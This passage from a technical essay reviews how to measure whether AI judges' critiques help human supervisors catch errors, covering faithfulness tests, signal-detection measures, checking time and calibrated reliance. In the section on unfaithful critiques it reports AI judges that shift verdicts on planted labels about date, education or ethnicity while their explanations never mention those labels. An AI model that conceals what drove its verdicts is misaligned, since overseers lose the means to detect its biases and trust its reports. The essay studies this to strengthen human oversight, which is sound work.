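The choice of matching model made little difference. Scores from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Qwen model without special reasoning training were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.983$). The ranking of judges was also similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

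The score measures recall, so 0.4 means that the judge gave 40% of the expert's reasons. It doesn't mean that the judge's other reasons are bad, since some may be good reasons that the expert left out. False reasons don't directly lower the score, although they use up places on a short list. The score of a second expert working from the same answers would be a fairer target than 1.0.

Wang and colleagues call the gap between verdicts and reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, and nothing in these results suggests that o3-mini was pretending. A simpler explanation is that it relied on superficial features that often go with better answers.

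Their training experiment bears more directly on whether good reasons help accuracy. Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons less like the experts'. They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reasons got no reward. Rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%, and the judge was more accurate than the one trained only on verdicts, by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another. So reasons and verdicts can improve together, at least in training. The experiment doesn't show that people found the new judge's verdicts easier to check.

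### Influences that critiques leave out

A judge can give the same reasons an expert would, even if those reasons didn't determine its verdict. A critique is faithful if it reports what influenced the judge. One way to test this is to change something that shouldn't matter and, if the verdict changes, check whether the critique mentions what was changed.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added invented labels to pairs of answers and asked GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash to pick the better one. A hundred pairs were short stories and a hundred were explanations answering factual questions. When the first explanation was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. Swapping the labels lowered this to 42%. Labels naming an expert or an unknown source as the author also shifted its choices. Neither judge ever mentioned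 a label when explaining its choices.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges still said nothing about the labels, but there were exceptions. These are some of the more informative results:

| Label | Judge and material | Shift toward the first label | Critiques that mention it |
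|---|---|---|---|
| From 2025 or from 1950 | Claude-3-Haiku, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| From 2025 or from 1950 | Qwen3-235B, explanations | 32 points | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B, explanations | −3 points | 46% |

In at least 48 of the 100 pairs, the verdict changed and neither critique mentioned education, so the 13% in the third row could make the critiques look more honest than they were. The 74-point shift means that the verdict changed in at least 74 pairs. Each pair produced two critiques, one for each arrangement of the labels, so 13% is 26 of 200 critiques. Even if those 26 all came from different pairs in which the verdict changed, at least 48 such pairs remain.

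The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity but hardly changed its choices overall. A mention therefore doesn't prove that the label affected the verdict. The size of the shift can also understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

A date is sometimes relevant to a factual question, since a 1950 explanation of genetics would probably be out of date. But if the judge preferred the newer answer for a sensible reason, its critique should have given that reason.

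These experiments tested only justifications written after a verdict, because the required reply format put the chosen answer before the explanation. A judge that writes its critique first might disclose more of what influenced it, though Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which reasoning written before an answer also omitted a bias.

The same test would be easy to run on a step judge. A tester could describe the refund agent as a trainee in one version of the record and as a senior agent in another, leaving every action unchanged. If the verdicts differ and the critiques mention only dates and policies, the critiques omit something that affected the verdicts.

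### Why one text score cannot replace the others

Text quality, usefulness for correction, faithfulness and legibility to people are four different quantities. A critique of the late refund can do well on some and badly on others:

| Critique | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Six paragraphs covering every point in the reference, with the dates near the end | Text quality | Legibility, if the supervisor stops reading early |
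| "The agent should have refused the refund." | Usefulness for correction | Text quality, because it gives no reason |
| "It had been 43 days and the limit is 30," from a judge that flags anything a trainee does | Text quality and legibility | Faithfulness |
| "I flagged this because the agent is a trainee." | Faithfulness | Text quality and usefulness for correction |

The third critique would help the supervisor with this refund, since she could check the dates and correctly uphold the verdict. But it would give her no reason to suspect that the judge is biased against trainees. However clearly the judge explained each verdict, she would need to compare its verdicts on many similar steps to detect the bias.

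## Measuring whether people catch the judge's errors

To find out whether critiques help the supervisor catch wrong verdicts, a tester has to give her some wrong verdicts and see how she responds. Scoring only the text of a critique doesn't measure its effect on her.

In the basic experiment, the tester runs the judge once, saves its verdicts and critiques, and picks a set of steps on which some of the verdicts are wrong. Checkers are randomly shown either the verdict alone or the verdict and its critique for each step, and they decide whether to keep or reject the verdict. Both versions must use the same saved verdicts. If the verdict-only version came from a separate run without critiques, the two sets of verdicts could differ in accuracy, and the tester would mistake that difference for the effect of reading a critique.

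No checker should see the same step twice, because they would remember it. The tester can split the steps into halves and give one group of checkers critiques for the first half only and another group critiques for the second half only. Every checker then works both with and without critiques, and every step is checked both ways.

The wrong verdicts can be the judge's own mistakes or planted ones. The judge's own mistakes come with the critiques it writes when it is wrong, but a good judge may make too few of them to study. To plant a mistake, the tester reverses a right verdict and changes the critique to match. If the verdict on step 5 of the refund became "correct" but the critique still counted 43 days, the mismatch would reveal the error. The tester can get a matching critique by asking the judge to argue for the reversed verdict, although it may be more or less convincing than a natural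 one.

The verdicts assumed to be right need checking as well. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) read every flag an AI auditor had raised on supposedly clean results and data, and found that some pointed to real defects in how Dong had built those items. A study of checkers with the same kind of mistake would count a justified rejection as a false alarm.

### Errors in the work and errors in the judge

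A critique can help people find the agent's errors while making them worse at finding the judge's, so a study that reports only the first effect can make critiques look better than they are. Suppose an agent gets 40 steps wrong, and the judge flags 32 of them and passes the other 8. When people see only the verdicts, they uphold 24 of the 32 flags and notice 4 of the 8 misses, so they find 28 of the agent's errors. When they also see critiques, they uphold 31 flags but notice only 1 miss, so they find 32. The critiques raise the share of the agent's errors that people find from 70% to 80%, but lower the share of the judge's misses that they find from 50% to about 13%.

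Real results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements. The majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see an AI judge's findings. Two reviewers who saw no findings marked an average of 26% of the same scenes. The findings may have alerted people to defects they would have missed. But reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, and only 46% of its findings were right according to labels made without the judge. Either the reviewers accepted many false findings or the unaided labels missed many defects, and it would take more reliable labels to tell which.

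### Early experiments on finding flaws

The best-known early experiments asked people to look for errors in the work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of a passage. Some labelers also saw eight critiques from a model trained to write them, which they could adopt or edit. They listed about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone.

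Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also used flaws they could verify. Labelers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Other labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% with critiques, each with a standard error of 5 points.

The people who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws others listed were valid. They accepted 73% of the flaws from unaided labelers and 71% of those from assisted labelers. Although the two rates were similar, assisted labelers listed more flaws, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

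McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique ChatGPT's code. Paid reviewers wrote reviews of the code, either from scratch or by editing a critique from CriticGPT. Other reviewers then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written each one.

The study used two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted some on purpose and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier reviewer had caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. Neither set represents natural mistakes that people tend to miss, because a natural bug entered the study only if someone had noticed it.

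On natural bugs, reviewers preferred the assisted reviews to the unaided ones 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as assisted people doing better than unaided people 60% of the time, but the figure measures only which written review was preferred, not how many bugs people found or whether they reached the right decision. Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unaided reviews about as often, 62.8% of the time.

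The human reviewers helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's mistakes. Reviews that people wrote with its help were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints. They still contained more of these than reviews that people wrote alone, so the reviewers had failed to remove some of its errors. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes labeled answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug.

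Another result doesn't isolate the effect of reading a critique. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more real problems than average. Isolating the critique's effect would require having a second person review those same answers without it.

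Listing flaws is also different from making the right decision, and both teams had less success when they tested decisions. Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose between answers and treated the combined judgments of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques improved the choices, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise.

McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers pairs of solutions to programming-competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Reviewers had to choose the right one within a time limit and without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly change how often they chose correctly. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to get hard pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. These decision tests are closer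 to the supervisor's job than the lists of flaws are, because a convincing false complaint can lead to the wrong choice.

### The sensitivity index

Two rates describe how well the checker decides whether the judge is wrong. $H$ is the share of wrong verdicts she rejects, and $F$ is the share of right verdicts she rejects. In the earlier formula for final accuracy, $H$ is $c$ and $F$ is $1-k$.

Signal-detection theory treats each verdict as giving the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong. She rejects it when the evidence passes her threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for her discrimination, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), and her threshold, written here as $\lambda$:

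$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \lambda = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A checker who rejects right and wrong verdicts equally often has a $d'$ of 0. A $d'$ of 1 means the average wrong verdict gives her one standard deviation more evidence of error than the average right one. A higher $\lambda$ means she needs more evidence before rejecting a verdict. The formulas assume that the evidence from right and wrong verdicts follows two bell curves of equal width, in which case the area under the ROC curve is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$.

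Some studies, including *Beyond AI advice* (2026), count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This gives the same $d'$ and only reverses the sign of the threshold.

Two groups can have the same final accuracy but different values of $d'$. The rates given earlier from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* yield a $d'$ of 0.02 for people who saw explanations and 0.38 for people who saw probabilities. The explanation group had almost no ability to tell wrong predictions from right ones, and matched the other group's accuracy only because the AI was usually right and they usually agreed with it.

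### Flaws that readers miss in an explanation

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people spot flaws in a model's explanation. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

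The researchers started with reasoning that had passed checks by a model and by human annotators. They left some of it clean and planted one flaw in the rest:

- **Omission:** they removed a step that the conclusion depended on.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a step to conflict with another one.
- **Hallucination:** they added a detail that was not in the image or the description.

Half of the verdicts matched the benchmark's moral label. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error, overall and for each kind of verdict. The $d'$ values are calculated from those shares, using the clean row for the false-alarm rate.

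| Reasoning shown | Overall | $d'$ | Right verdict | $d'$ | Wrong verdict | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | | 4% | | 27% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 1.25 | 48% | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 55% | 1.88 | 82% | 1.53 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 51% | 1.78 | 78% | 1.39 |

For omissions, the overall figure comes from

$$d' = z(0.394) - z(0.155) = -0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75$$

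Each overall value has a sampling margin of about 0.3, so the gap between omissions and the other two flaws is well beyond chance. This is a problem for critiques, because a critique may gloss over a failed check by leaving something out. The most dangerous critique of the refund listed everything the agent had looked at but omitted the two dates.

When the verdict was wrong, people reported every kind of flaw more often, but they also reported far more errors in clean reasoning. $d'$ fell in all three rows, meaning they were worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean. They seem to have objected more readily because they disagreed with the conclusion. The 27% may also reflect a fair inference that tidy reasoning must contain an error somewhere if it reaches a wrong verdict. The values for right verdicts are imprecise because, with about 100 people in each group, 4% is only about four false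 alarms.

The study also shows that a bad explanation can lower people's agreement with a right verdict. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with right verdicts was 5.86 when the reasoning was clean and 4.62 when it contained a contradiction. People already disagreed with most of the wrong verdicts, so the contradiction made almost no difference to those (2.54 and 2.45).

These results only partly apply to step judges. The explanations supported moral judgments about images, where most people have their own opinions and the "right" answer is a majority view, whereas a supervisor checking a refund has to look up facts. Every participant also saw reasoning, so the study cannot show whether people would have caught more wrong verdicts without it.

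Clearer instructions might help people notice omissions. Park and colleagues gave an AI checker the same explanations with three different prompts. When asked the general question that people had received, it found 31% of omissions and objected to 20% of clean reasoning. When the prompt defined the three kinds of flaw, it found 79% of omissions with no increase in false alarms, and its $d'$ rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. Also telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50% and $d'$ fell to 1.28. The study didn't test the definitions on people, but an experiment on critiques could easily include them, as long as both arms get the same instructions.

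### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that". The three versions were almost the same length. People reported an error 50.4% of the time with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone had a statistically significant effect on error reports, but not on agreement or self-reported trust.

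The paper interprets this as confident wording reducing people's scrutiny. But the three rates average about 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% average for the three flawed kinds, so they appear to include clean reasoning, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Confident wording may have made people less ready to report errors in both flawed and clean reasoning, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

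The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more real flaws. But a tester needs the false-alarm rate for each tone to distinguish a loss of discrimination from a higher threshold. They could run this check on a step judge by writing a hedged and a confident version of each critique with the same facts, then computing $d'$ for each tone.

### Experts checking a judge's scores

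*EduPanel* comes closer to the supervisor's situation because its experts checked an AI judge's scores. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos unaided, scoring each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's score and rationale for each aspect, rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale, and could revise their own rating.

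The researchers changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. After they discarded changes that could not be verified from the video, 26 planted errors remained, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. The agreement ratings separated these from the judge's correct scores with an area under the curve of 0.77. The 44% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier give a $d'$ of 1.13, which corresponds to an area of 0.79, so the two measures agree well. Experts caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

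This is encouraging evidence that experts don't accept a judge's output blindly, but several features of the study made the errors easier to catch than they might be in practice:

- The experts had already formed their own opinion of each video, whereas a busy supervisor may see the verdict before she has thought about the step.
- *EduPanel* describes changing the scores but not rewriting the rationales. If the original rationales stayed in place, the mismatch could have exposed some errors.
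- The comparison left out six natural mistakes, in which the judge's unaltered score was more than a point from the reference. The 0.77 therefore applies only to planted errors.

The experts' own ratings also improved. On the 86 ratings where the researchers had not changed the judge's score, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The design can't isolate the effect of the rationales, because the score and rationale always appeared together. The judge's scores were closer to the reference than the experts' were, with an average error of 0.55 points over all 120 ratings, so an expert could have improved by moving toward the judge's score without reading the rationale.

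Every expert also rated the videos without the judge's help before rating them with it. The ratings might have improved anyway with a second look or more practice with the scale, and no group rated the videos twice without the judge.

The reference ratings were biased toward the judge because the researcher who settled them had read the judge's commentary, along with the experts' first ratings and discussion. Revising a rating toward the judge's could therefore bring it closer to the reference partly because the judge had influenced the reference. With references based only on the experts' unaided ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. Some benefit remains, but it could come from seeing the judge's score, reading its rationale or taking a second look.

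The experts changed only 21% of their ratings where the judge's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. *EduPanel* takes this to mean that people can recognize an error without acting on it. But an expert whose own rating was already sensible had no reason to change it after spotting a bad score from the judge. A supervisor acts on an error by overturning the verdict, so an experiment on critiques should directly record whether the supervisor does so.

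### Changing what the checker sees

A later paper, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), asked people to find the exact step that contained an error in a model's reasoning. They found it 66.1% of the time when the reasoning was plain text and 85.2% when it was an interactive graph. Asking for the location is a stricter test than the yes-or-no question in *Critical or Compliant?*, where someone could get credit for noticing a planted contradiction while objecting to something else. A study of step critiques could have the checker mark the sentence she disbelieves or the earlier step that contradicts it.

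Removing the verdict may help more than rewording the critique. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its labels, explanations and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A third arm that gives the supervisor only the relevant evidence, such as the delivery date and the returns policy, would show whether the supervisor needs the judge's argument.

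The largest gain comes from a study of people reporting illegal online content. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "Evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI had picked the wrong legal provision, people with Evaluative AI chose the right one 28 percentage points more often than people with conventional explanations. Like any catch rate, this gain has to be read together with the result when the AI was right.

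Other attempts have been less successful. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people researched the claims in long answers from GPT-4, and one group also received research guidance that GPT-4 had written. The paper concludes that it is hard to give people meaningful help when they know that an AI is right most of the time. A supervisor with a good judge also knows that it is usually right.

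## Measuring how long checking takes

A critique that doesn't help people catch more errors could still be useful if it saves them time, because checking an agent's work unaided is slow. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check 20 runs of agents that search the web and write research reports. A program had already split the runs into about 8,800 actions and claims. At 10 to 20 seconds each, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run. This total equals the time spent on the individual actions and claims, so it seems to leave out the time the annotators first spent reading each run from start to finish.

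Other estimates vary with the length of the run and the care taken. *TRAIL* (2025) reports that marking the errors in one agent's record took people 30 to 40 minutes, or nearly two hours with four rounds of verification. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by search agents averaged about 65,000 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, reading a run of that length would take over three hours, so the annotators started from likely error locations that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed.

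### Speed and missed errors

Checking time alone does not show how well someone checked, because the fastest way to finish is to accept every verdict without reading anything. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in place.

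Suppose our supervisor checks whole agent runs, and one run in five contains a mistake that the judge has marked "correct". When she sees only verdicts, she spends six minutes on a run and catches half of these mistakes. With critiques she spends three minutes and catches 45%. If a share $\pi$ of runs is flawed, she catches a share $H$ of the mistakes, and a check takes $t$ minutes, then

$$\text{mistakes caught per hour} = \frac{60}{t}\,\pi H$$

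This gives $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ without critiques and $20 \times 0.2 \times 0.45 = 1.8$ with them. These are the results for 100 runs:

| | Verdicts only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check 100 runs | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Mistakes caught (of 20) | 10 | 9 |
| Share of mistakes missed | 50% | 55% |
| Mistakes caught per hour | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If she has to check every run, the share of mistakes she misses matters most. Working faster doesn't give her more mistakes to find, and she misses one more with the critiques. The critiques also save five hours, and Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors missed, which here gives 300 minutes per error. The critiques are worth using if a missed mistake takes less than five hours to fix later, which is probably true of an $80 refund but probably not of a wrong entry in a medical record.

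If she can only check a sample, the number of mistakes she catches per hour matters more. With five hours and 1,000 runs, she could check 50 runs without critiques and catch 5 mistakes, or check 100 with critiques and catch 9. Most of the mistakes are in runs she never opens, so she catches more by checking more runs, even if she is slightly less thorough on each.

Neither figure includes the time spent after she objects. Suppose each mistaken objection takes up 15 minutes of a colleague's time, and she wrongly objects to 5% of the 80 sound runs without critiques and 15% with them. Her 4 mistaken objections without critiques add one hour, and her 12 with critiques add three. This removes most of the advantage of critiques, since she now catches 10 mistakes in 11 hours without them (0.9 per hour) and 9 in 8 hours with them (1.1 per hour).

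AI assistance can make human review both faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court claims that the defendant had not answered. The assistant cut review time by 24% to 34% and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points.

### Letting checkers choose their time, or fixing it

In a self-paced experiment, checkers take as long as they like, and the tester records both the time and the decision. This is closer to ordinary work because it includes how soon people decide to stop. But time and catch rate change together, so if people with critiques catch fewer errors, the critiques may have misled them or may just have encouraged them to finish early.

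A fixed-time experiment gives everyone the same number of minutes per run, so differences in the catch rate can't come from some people spending longer. But it can't measure time saved, and people may not check for that long outside the experiment.

The two designs can give opposite results for the same checkers. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory for the chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes:

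$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error for someone who keeps looking. In the example, catching 50% in six minutes implies a $\kappa$ of 8.7 minutes, and catching 45% in three minutes implies 5.0. The formula then predicts these catch rates under a fixed limit:

| Time allowed | Verdicts only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 29% | 45% |
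| 6 minutes | 50% | 70% |

The critiques seem slightly harmful when the supervisor decides how long to spend checking, but very helpful when the tester decides. She searches better with the critiques but stops too soon, so the fix would be to have her search for longer.

The formula assumes that anyone who searches long enough will find the error. That may be false if a persuasive critique convinces the checker that there is nothing to find. Testing two or three time limits would help detect this. If longer limits stop raising the catch rate for checkers who see critiques but keep raising it for those who don't, the critiques are probably causing checkers to miss some errors.

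An experiment by Lijo shows how much stopping early can matter, although the reviewer was an AI model rather than a person. The model checked AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, against company filings.

When the prompt gave the share of faulty briefs as 3% instead of the true share, the reviewer made about 7 fewer lookups out of a possible 9. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true share. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only because it checked less. A fixed-time test could miss an effect like this because it keeps the checker from stopping early.

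In an early large study, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people a strict 45 seconds to judge each mathematics solution and collected 15,983 judgments. The participants could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they had to guess if time ran out. Training only for correct answers made the solutions less legible, and people also took longer to judge them correctly. Training for checkability made people faster from one round to the next.

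With such a short time limit, a solution can look illegible just because it is long. The model trained for correctness began solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer, so some of the loss may come from the extra reading time rather than from confusing reasoning.

In Kirchner and colleagues' pilot study, ten people judged solutions over about a month, starting with those from the earliest round of training. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results, and in the main study they assigned solutions at random and capped each person's work at four hours. A test of critiques would have the same problem if everyone began with verdicts only and saw critiques later, because any speed gained through practice would look like time saved by the critiques. Half of the checkers should start with critiques, and everyone should do a few practice runs before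 the timing begins.

### Timing the first correct detection

The clock should start when the run appears on the screen and stop when the checker first marks the actual mistake. A wrong objection doesn't stop the clock, so the time spent on it counts. If the checker accepts the run or reaches the time limit, the tester records "not found" and the time.

Averaging only the successful searches can be misleading. Suppose ten people have ten minutes to find an error. With verdicts only, eight find it, in six minutes on average. With critiques, four find it, in three minutes on average. Critiques seem to halve the search time, but half as many people find the error. Counting each miss as the full ten minutes gives averages of 6.8 minutes without critiques and 7.2 with them.

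Plotting the share of all errors found by each minute avoids having to assign a time to missed errors. Someone who accepts a flawed run after two minutes has finished checking, and stays in the total as a miss. The Kaplan–Meier curve, the usual method for incomplete times, is unsuitable here if it treats that person as having dropped out, because it would assume that she could still have found the error at the same rate as those who kept looking.

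*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports how long people took to correctly reject a web-browsing agent's wrong answers. Twelve participants judged whether the agent's answers were right, with a soft limit of five minutes each. They used either the standard record of the agent's actions or a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them and linked to the evidence. Correct rejections took an average of 271 seconds with the standard record and 230 seconds with the new interface, though the 95% interval for the effect includes no change.

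The published averages are detailed enough to recover the missing counts. People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The average time across all 24, including the ones people missed, fell from 262 seconds to 232 with the new interface. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. The new interface may have saved about half a minute per wrong answer without helping people catch more of them.

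Sound runs need timing too, because the supervisor spends most of her day on them. If each of the six refund steps came with a 40-word critique, she would have 240 extra words to read, which takes about a minute. Over forty conversations, that adds 40 minutes to her morning. The critiques save time only if they spare her more than a minute of looking things up per conversation.

### Why testers analyze the logarithm of time

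Most checks take a few minutes, but a few take half an hour, and those few can dominate an average. Taking logarithms reduces their influence and puts proportional changes on the same footing, so that going from 2 minutes to 1 counts the same as going from 20 to 10. The difference between the two groups' average log times converts back into a ratio:

$$\text{time ratio} = \exp\left(\overline{\ln t}_{\text{critiques}} - \overline{\ln t}_{\text{verdicts}}\right)$$

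A ratio of 0.8 means that a typical check is 20% shorter with critiques. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* analyzed decision times this way, after replacing the most extreme 1% at each end with less extreme values. It also ran a rank-based test on the raw times.

To estimate how many staff hours critiques will save, a manager needs the change in total hours, which can differ from the change in time for a typical check. Lijo reanalyzed a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of experienced programmers working on 246 tasks. AI tools made the typical task 19% slower, as measured on the log scale, but added 24% to total hours. In one constructed case, AI adds about 10% to the time for a typical task but cuts total hours by about 10%, because it saves the most time on long tasks. A report should therefore give total hours as well as the log-scale result.

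### One hour to find planted errors

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested whether an AI auditor helps people find more errors in a limited time. They used DiscoveryAgent, a system of AI agents that carries out scientific research, to write a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They then planted 36 errors that misreported the code or the agents' records, leaving out errors that were too obvious or almost impossible to find in the time.

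Eight reviewers each had an hour and timed themselves. Four had the paper and the code, and could search by keyword but not use AI tools. The other four also had the system's full records and an audit agent that answered questions about them.

| | Paper and code | With audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

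Queen and colleagues describe this as 14 times as many valid errors. The audit agent probably helped, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the four unaided reviewers found only one planted error between them. Reviewers with the agent found many more errors per hour, but on average they still missed about 90% of the planted errors, far too many for a journal that wanted every error caught.

The remaining findings numbered 20 in the unaided group and 19 in the assisted group, so the agent did not lead people to make more unmatched objections. It is unclear how many were false alarms, because an AI-written paper may contain real errors that nobody planted. The study therefore can't show how much of a writer's time mistaken complaints would waste.

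It also can't isolate the effect of a written critique, because the assisted group had extra records and could question the agent, while the other group had no AI help. A test of critiques should give both groups the same records and verdicts, and should also include the AI working alone. In a separate test by Queen and colleagues, an audit agent with the system's records looked for 25 altered claims in a list of 50 and reached an F1 of 0.965. That was an easier task than reviewing a whole paper, but it raises the possibility that the agent would have found more of the planted errors without the reviewers.

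## Measuring whether people trust the judge when they should

A supervisor who lacks the time to check every verdict has to take some on trust. Her trust is well calibrated if she relies on verdicts about as much as their accuracy warrants. The best evidence of this comes from counting separately how often she relies on right verdicts and how often she relies on wrong ones.

### Agreement and recovery

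Agreement is the share of right verdicts that a checker accepts, and recovery is the share of wrong ones that she corrects. These are the $k$ and $c$ in the formula for final accuracy. Rejecting a right verdict is under-reliance, and accepting a wrong one is over-reliance. If the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "wrong", overturning a mistaken verdict always gives the right one, so recovery and the rate of over-reliance add up to 100%. On a question with several options, they may add up to less, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

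In a task with two possible answers, if a checker can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones, her agreement and recovery add up to 100%, whether she accepts 95% of all verdicts or 50%. Only the amount above 100% reflects an ability to tell them apart.

Without the judge, a checker would still make some of the errors she accepts from it. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people working alone gave the wrong rating to 38.5% of the sentences that the AI also got wrong. The study therefore counts it as over-reliance only when people with AI help do worse on such sentences than people without it.

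Another solution is to record each person's own answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes two rates that use it:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{started wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept their own right answer}}{\text{started right, AI wrong}}$$

These rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Making people commit to an answer first can reduce over-reliance, so the rates may look better in an experiment than they would in ordinary work.

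Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that reliance should not be graded by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is a fairer way to grade a single decision, but a tester seldom knows how likely each is to be right on a given verdict. Over many verdicts, agreement and recovery still measure how well a checker separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

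A tester can apply part of Fok and Weld's idea by grouping the verdicts by kind. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of its verdicts about dates and 60% of its verdicts about tone. If a supervisor accepts 80% of each kind, she has not adjusted her trust to the judge's strengths, and a single acceptance rate for all verdicts would hide this.

### Stated confidence and self-reported trust

The tester can also ask the checker how likely each of her decisions is to be right. Suppose she makes 100 decisions. She gives 60 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 45 are. She gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 26 are right. Her average confidence is 78% and her accuracy is 71%, so she is overconfident by 7 points. The usual calibration error compares the two within each group $b$ of decisions:

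$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$$

Her calibration error is larger than 7 points because her slight underconfidence on the second group no longer cancels part of her overconfidence on the first. A low error isn't enough, though, because if she had said "71%" every time, the error would be zero but her confidence wouldn't help anyone tell which decisions needed a second look.

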